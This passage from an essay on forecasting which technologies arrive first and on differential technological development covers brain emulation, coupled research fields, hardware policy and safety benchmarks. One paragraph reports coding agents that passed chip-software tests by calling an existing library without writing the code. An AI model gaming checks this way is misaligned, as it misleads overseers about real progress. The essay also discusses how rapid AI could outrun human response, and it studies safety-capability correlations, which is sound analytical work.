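Here a and b are the standard deviations of the two dates, and r is the correlation between them. If the dates are independent, r is 0 and the gap has a standard deviation of about 14 years. The expected gap of five years is small by comparison, so A comes first only 64% of the time (assuming the dates follow a bell curve). If r is 0.9, most surprises delay or speed up both technologies together, so the standard deviation of the gap falls to about 4.5 years and A comes first 87% of the time.

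| Correlation between the dates | Chance that A comes first | Chance if someone brings B forward by a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 61% | 59% |
| 0 | 64% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 81% |

The uncertainty about each date is the same in every row. A forecaster could therefore have little idea when either technology will arrive but still be fairly confident about which will come first. Competition for the same money can make the order harder to predict, because a breakthrough that speeds up one technology may delay the other.

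The last column is relevant to Eth's case for neural probes. Eth expected them to help emulation arrive before neuromorphic AI, but also to help neuromorphic AI arrive before AI built from the ground up, which Eth considered the safer of the two. Eth still favoured the probes because emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together, while AI built from the ground up was more likely to arrive much earlier or later. A small speed-up is more likely to change the order when the arrival dates are close. In the table, bringing B forward by a year makes the most difference when the correlation is 0.9, because the gap is then least uncertain.

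Progress in A and B can be highly correlated because they share a common cause or because progress in one affects the other. The difference may not matter for predicting which arrives first, but it is crucial for changing the order. If faster progress in B also speeds up A, bringing B forward by a year will close the gap between them by less than a year.

Correlation also helps less in predicting which technology comes first when the same surprise shifts their dates by different amounts. If B's date has a standard deviation of 20 years instead of ten, A has only a 66% chance of coming first, even with a correlation of 0.9. Forecasters usually have to guess the correlation, so they should report the result for several values.

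### Does AI advance first where computers can check the answers?

To estimate how much AI will speed up each prerequisite, some forecasters assume that AI advances first where a computer can check the results. For example, a computer can run a program's tests or verify every line of a formal mathematical proof. Developers can then let an AI model attempt a problem thousands of times and train it on the successful attempts, without paying people to grade its work.

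Zanichelli and colleagues list areas in which AI has approached, matched or passed human performance. Chess, Go, software development and parts of mathematics fit the rule well, but natural language does not, because no simple program can check whether an essay is good. Language models learn by predicting the next word of existing text, which supplies the right answer automatically, so the rule could be broadened to include them. But almost any large collection of data would then count as a check, and the rule would no longer predict much.

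Correcting brain maps is a more demanding test because no program can tell for certain whether two fragments belong to the same neuron, so the rule predicts slow progress. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could spot split and merge errors in electron microscope images. Without worked examples, two leading general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored between 57% and 73% on mouse and fly neurons, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the smaller open models did no better than chance.

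Training made a large difference. After Li and colleagues trained three open models on about 530,000 earlier decisions by experts, the best model scored 95% on split errors and 91% on merge errors across four species, about as good as a network built specially for the task. The decisions came from a collection of more than 716,000 that Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) had released for this purpose in *ConnectomeBench2*.

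AI could therefore learn the task quickly without an automatic check, because people had already done the checking by hand. A better rule may be that AI advances first where feedback is plentiful and easy to obtain, whether it comes from a program or from stored human decisions. The general models' low scores also suggest that AI's visual perception can lag behind its other abilities until developers train it on relevant images.

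An automatic check can also pass an agent that hasn't done the intended task. Some coding agents passed tests of chip software by calling an existing library instead of writing the code themselves. Fast progress on a test may therefore overstate progress on the task it is meant to measure.

All these examples are weak evidence for or against the rule, because people chose them after seeing how well AI had done. Software and mathematics also attract many AI researchers and have a lot of public data, either of which could explain the progress. In a fairer test, people who do not know AI's record would rate a long list of tasks by how easily a computer can check them. Researchers could then see whether AI improves faster at the tasks with the highest ratings.

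The rule matters most for predicting when AI will automate AI research. If AI becomes excellent at mathematics, it will probably also get good at the parts of AI research that a computer can check, such as making code run faster. It may struggle more to choose which expensive experiment to run, because results can take months and a small trial may not predict what happens at full scale. If AI made 60% of the work 20 times faster and left the rest unchanged, research would go only about 2.3 times as fast. Anyone predicting full automation, whether soon or in decades, therefore needs to explain how quickly AI could learn to do the remaining 40%.

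### How earlier forecasts of order have done

Forecasts of the order in which capabilities will arrive are easiest to judge when they include a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives capability A an 87% chance of coming first scores 0.02 if it does and 0.76 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Most forecasts about brain emulation gave no probabilities, so we can judge them only roughly.

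Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed researchers on which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence included emulation among their choices, but none of those from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors did. The second group has been right so far. AI has advanced rapidly without emulation, and no one has emulated even a worm faithfully.

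Eth's expectation that AI built from the ground up would arrive at a very different time from the brain-based routes also looks right so far, although Eth did not predict which would come first. The automated microscopes in Sandberg and Bostrom's plan have produced complete maps of the fly brain without nanoscale probes. This supports their plan for finding the wiring but does not show whether their plan for modelling the neurons would work.

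Wellcome's report correctly identified correction as the main bottleneck in mapping a mouse brain, and set a goal of completing the map in 10 to 15 years. AI has since reduced the expected work much faster than that timetable implied. In December 2024, Payne predicted that the map could be finished in five years. Schons also considers five years possible, at a cost of $100 million. Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, is developing a method that gives neurons different combinations of proteins so that software can tell them apart. Schons's forecast relies partly on the same method, so if it fails on large brains, both forecasts will probably be wrong.

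Forecasts of which technology will arrive first can all be wrong for the same reason. If AI progress suddenly stalled, emulation, neuromorphic AI and many other technologies would all start catching up with it. So if a forecaster correctly predicts that AI will arrive before ten other technologies, that may be little better evidence of skill than a single correct prediction.

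## Deciding which technologies to speed up or hold back

Governments and donors who can forecast the order in which technologies will arrive may also try to change it. Differential technological development aims to do this, but it can fail when the technologies are coupled, because research on a protective technology may also speed up the dangerous one.

### From nanotechnology to low-emission energy

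The term "differential technological development" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, because some people will always evade a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, where a single violation could kill everyone.

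People have some control over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons.

He also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them build defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that many people would now call work on superintelligence protective. If superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, it would increase the danger from nanotechnology.

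Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and charities. They distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risks of another technology.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
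| Defensive technology | Leaves the risky technology as it is but limits the harm | Encryption that quantum computers cannot break |
| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

The examples come from a later chapter, also called *Differential technology development*, by Anders Sandberg, who helped write the preprint. Solar power is the best evidence that deliberate support can work. Solar panels were expensive at first, but their price fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped.

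The claims have become more modest over time. The original working paper proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. A revision in December 2023 described the approach as one lens among others, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), gave it a new name. According to all three versions, the policy works only if people can anticipate a technology's effects and speed up or delay its arrival, and both are sometimes possible.

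### How coupling reduces the gain

The earlier two-field growth model can show how much coupling between the fields reduces the benefit. In this example, research effort grows by 2% a year in the first field, which is protective, and by 5% a year in the second, which is dangerous. Each field draws half its knowledge from the other.

Suppose a funder raises the growth of protective research by two percentage points, to 4%. If the fields were not linked, protective progress would speed up by two points and dangerous progress would not change, so the relative gain would be two points. With the links, protective progress speeds up by only 1.5 points and dangerous progress speeds up by 0.5, which halves the relative gain to one point.

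The table compares this with slowing dangerous research by two points. Its dates are based on the assumption that the protective technology arrives when its field's knowledge has doubled, and the dangerous one when its field's knowledge has grown by a factor of 2.5.

| Policy | Protective progress per year | Dangerous progress per year | Relative gain | Protective technology arrives | Dangerous technology arrives |
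|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.75% | 4.25% | – | 26 years | 22 years |
| Speed up protective research | 4.25% | 4.75% | 1 point | 17 years | 20 years |
| Slow dangerous research | 2.25% | 2.75% | 1 point | 31 years | 34 years |
| Both | 3.75% | 3.25% | 2 points | 19 years | 29 years |

Speeding up protective research or slowing dangerous research would each, on its own, put the protective technology first by about three years. But speeding up protective research also brings the dangerous technology two years closer, while slowing dangerous research delays the protective technology by five years. People who expect other benefits from these fields will prefer to speed up protective research, while those who think society needs more time to prepare will prefer to slow dangerous research.

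The relative gain also depends on how strongly knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, which the model calls β. Let c be the share of the dangerous field's citations that go to the protective field. For each point by which protective progress speeds up, dangerous progress speeds up by:

leak = βc ÷ (1 − β + βc)

| Share of the dangerous field's citations going to the protective field | Leak if β = 0.5 | Leak if β = 0.94 |
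|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Pichler and colleagues' ten-year estimate of 0.94 is probably too high. If it were right, even a weak link between the fields would eventually pass on almost half the gain.

### What the calculation leaves out

In this model, the leak is always below 1, meaning that protective research always advances its own field more than the dangerous one. This result follows from the model's equations, so it is not evidence that protective research is safe to fund. The model treats knowledge as a smooth quantity, but some technologies, such as brain emulation, are useless until nearly complete, so research on them can advance the dangerous field long before it provides protection.

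The dates also depend on the invented thresholds. If the protective technology needed three times today's knowledge instead of twice, the funder's programme would bring it forward from 40 years to 26. The dangerous technology would still arrive first, in 20 years instead of 22. The period without protection would shrink from more than 18 years to less than seven, but it would start sooner. This would help if the risk builds up year by year, but do harm if disaster is likely as soon as the technology arrives.

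The model also assumes that both fields settle into their new growth rates immediately, and that the funder knows which field is protective. If there is a 30% chance that the funder has mistaken one field for the other, the expected relative gain falls from 1 point to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

### The dispute over brain emulation

Bostrom worried that emulation research could lead to neuromorphic AI. Even if it did not, it is unclear how much emulation would improve safety. *Superintelligence 27* summarises three possible advantages and Bostrom's doubts about each.

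- People understand how human minds behave, but they would understand modified emulations less well, and engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand.
- Emulations would inherit human values. However, a crude emulation might be good enough to do paid work without copying a person's values faithfully, and people are often unkind.
- The change to a world with superhuman minds might be slower, which would leave more time to react. It would also make it more likely that several rival powers emerge, which Bostrom considered bad.

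Emulations might also later build advanced AI, so the world would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. The second could be safer than going straight to AI, because fast, intelligent emulations would be better able to control an AI. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of disaster, while emulation carries an 8% risk and AI built afterwards carries 12%. Emulation would then cut the risk from AI by two-fifths, but the combined risk of the second route would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.88, or about 19%, almost the same as going straight to AI.

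Bostrom therefore thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who doubt that anyone will learn to control AI, expect emulation and AI to arrive close together, and worry less about neuromorphic AI and the second transition.

One compromise is to fund better brain scanning but not better models of neurons. Brain emulation needs both, but AI developers might have more use for the models, which describe how brain cells process information and learn. A map of the brain's wiring would be less useful to them if artificial neurons behave too differently from real ones to work with the same wiring.

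One objection is that AI developers may be able to use a scan without understanding it. They could train a network to imitate recorded brain activity, as they already train language models to imitate text, and plenty of this data would exist long before anyone had scanned a whole human brain. This objection applies more to recordings of living brains than to wiring maps of dead tissue, so a funder could further limit how much brain scanning helps AI by supporting only the maps.

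The other objection is that the compromise may achieve little, because avoiding the leak can mean not funding the work that matters. The compromise makes sense only while scanning is the bottleneck, or if someone else is likely to develop the neuron models anyway.

The 2026 memo estimated a one-day leak from $100 million of emulation research. Whether that is negligible depends on how much sooner emulation would arrive with the same money. If it would also arrive only a day sooner, the programme has not improved the order in which the technologies arrive.

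### The dispute over faster hardware

Bostrom argued that faster progress in computer hardware probably makes AI more dangerous. It brings advanced AI sooner, when people have had less time to learn how to control it. It also lets developers use brute-force computation to build a powerful system with less understanding of how it works.

A third reason is that if a lot of computing power is already available when someone discovers how to build human-level AI, the system could quickly run faster or in many copies. People would have less time to respond and less chance of limiting its access to computers. Small projects, which Bostrom expected to be less careful, would also find it easier to compete. He saw one possible benefit in a rapid change, which is more likely to leave a single power in charge and so could prevent a dangerous contest between rivals.

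*Superintelligence 27* includes Kenzi Amodei's reply to Bostrom's view that the world already has enough computing power for most uses that help people communicate and think. Amodei argues that people in the 1800s could have said the same about machines and would have been wrong. The benefits of future hardware are hard to name, but the internet was also hard to predict.

The other reply starts from the lack of any sign of alien civilisations among roughly 10²² detectable stars, which suggests that something usually stops life from spreading through space. If that obstacle lies in our future, it is probably not an AI that takes over and expands, since such an AI would be as visible as any other civilisation. Dangers that come before AI would then be worse than they seem, and delaying AI would leave people exposed to them for longer.

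This second argument is weak evidence for faster chips. An AI could destroy a civilisation without spreading, so the empty sky does not rule out this possibility. The obstacle may also lie in our past, for example if life very rarely begins. Amodei's first reply is stronger, but it shows only that faster hardware has unknown benefits, and faster hardware could also have unknown harms.

People who care mainly about those alive today have another reason to want faster progress, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying of disease or old age. *Superintelligence 27* adds that this reason weakens once people alive today have a reasonable chance of living much longer anyway, since they would then lose more in a disaster.

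Measuring how fields affect one another helps estimate how much a slowdown would achieve. At the rates described earlier, better computing per dollar directly provides only 10% to 15% of the growth in effective computing for AI, so halving the pace of hardware progress would directly cut that growth by only about 5% to 8%. Companies might add to this effect by spending less on chips that improved more slowly, or offset some of it by putting more work into algorithms. Slower hardware progress would also hinder safety researchers, who need computers for their experiments.

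### When safety research also improves AI

The same problem arises within AI between safety research and capability research, which aims to improve how well models perform tasks in general. Nielsen thinks some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. AI companies often argue that they have to build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. If they are right, slowing capability research would also slow safety research.

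Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, put them on the same scale, and calculated the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation.

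Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. If no models are tied, the rank correlation is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models. If four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 for capability and 1, 3, 2 and 4 for safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means exactly opposite ones.

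| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising common moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| GCG | Refusing harmful requests despite text added to defeat the refusal | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
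| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

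Small changes in scoring can greatly change the result. For example, two common scores measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, used earlier to judge forecasts, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. The other score removes the part of the Brier score that rewards being right more often, and it correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

The figures describe models from 2024 or earlier and should not be applied to current ones. Such correlations can also change greatly when more models are compared. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on two tests of AI agents' safety. One test measured whether models recognised harmless behaviour as harmless, and the other whether they refused to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02.

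Benchmarks with similar names can also measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, matched scores on reasoning tests more closely than they matched scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already warned against using part of BBQ as a safety measure, yet Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

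Even a reliable correlation between safety and capability across finished models would not show whether safety research speeds up capability, because the developers with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety. To measure this effect, researchers would need to apply a safety method to one copy of a model, leave an identical copy unchanged, and compare both on safety and capability. If the method raised both, they could then check whether it improved safety more than ordinary capability research of the same cost. The experiment would still miss the effect of ideas that other developers later borrow.

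AI may now change the balance between the two kinds of research. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents had a measure of each kind of misbehaviour, so they could test whether a method worked.

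Models are much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Someone guessing at random would match or beat the best model about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessers would do so more often.

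AI could speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capability research. Suppose AI makes measurable work ten times faster, and such work takes up half of the time spent on safety research but 80% of the time spent on capability research (both shares are invented). Safety research would go about 1.8 times as fast and capability research about 3.6 times as fast. To help safety research keep up, a funder might do more good by developing measurements for neglected safety problems, or by paying experts to judge proposals, than by buying more AI agents.

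### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

Nielsen objects that people often cannot agree on which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks purely defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack first, and its rival may attack before the shield is finished. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or they might let companies and governments influence what people think.

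In Nielsen's experience, thoughtful people often disagree about the same technology, with some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. Bostrom listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Even vaccines can help an attacker whose own side is immune, though Nielsen thinks they are clearly protective on balance.

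Sandberg's chapter gives an example of how badly experts can misjudge the value of research. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and allowed him to publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth aircraft.

Sandberg replies that some cases are still fairly clear, such as solar power, which is roughly good, and a new long-lasting poison, which is roughly bad. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, as with the enormous energy of nuclear reactions. It is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to see its effects. On this view, a funder can be more confident about a narrow product with one direct use than about general-purpose technologies such as AI and computer chips, whose effects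 are among the hardest to classify as good or bad.

### Whether anyone can change the order

Sceptics can also doubt that funders have much influence. Bostrom himself has proposed a "technology completion conjecture", under which continued research will eventually give people every important capability that technology makes possible. Sandberg's chapter reviews many attempts to ban technologies and finds that none worked completely. But the policy requires only that funders can affect timing, and a technology that will arrive eventually may still arrive in 20 years or in 40.

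Bans on a technology tend to work when it needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the ban. Bans on human reproductive cloning have worked mainly because demand is low. They tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to want it, as the United States found when it tried to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s.

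Advanced chips have features of both. They are in great demand, but their production depends on a few suppliers. Nielsen points to ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits. From 2018, the US government pressed for limits on ASML's sales to China. Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. He compares bans to door locks, which are worth having even though a determined burglar can get past them.

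An advantage of speeding up a protective technology over banning a dangerous one is that it does not require everyone to agree. Suppose 20 independent groups each have a 5% chance of deciding to develop a dangerous technology. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Likewise, a protective project has a 64% chance of finding a backer if 20 independent funders each have a 5% chance of supporting it.

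Money can also bring technologies forward. Sandberg's chapter estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each saved a decade or more, although both had a large share of a superpower's budget and a rival to beat. Few protective technologies will get that kind of support. Speeding up a protective technology is also harder when a rival sees it as a threat, as with the missile shield.

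### The evidence a funder should ask for

A funder should first ask several people from different fields to independently write down how the technology would reduce risk and how someone could misuse it. If they all call it protective but give incompatible reasons, they have not really agreed. Nielsen recommends repeating such evaluations regularly, because a technology's effects can change as other technologies arrive.

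Applicants should then show that their work addresses the bottleneck and that nobody else would soon do it anyway. Companies often supply safety without outside help when customers can see the danger. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety much less well when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or falls on other people, so a grant is likely to make more difference in those cases.

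The applicants should also estimate how much their work would speed up technologies it isn't meant to. For brain mapping, they could find out which AI developers used earlier maps and whether the maps changed what those developers built. It would be even better to compare those projects with similar AI projects that could not use the data. For an AI safety method, they should report its effect on both safety and capability in the same model, using more than one benchmark for each, and repeat the test on models of several sizes.

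With ranges for the leak and the arrival dates, a forecaster can simulate the future with and without the grant. The funder needs to see how much the grant changes the chance that protection comes first, how much sooner the danger arrives because of the grant, and how long people would be unprotected.

If these estimates are very uncertain, the funder can pay for the work in stages and decide in advance which findings would end it. In the earlier example, where emulation was 21 years away and neuromorphic AI was 20, the plan failed if the elasticity was above about 0.5. The funder could first pay to measure the elasticity, then stop if the evidence suggests it is above that level.
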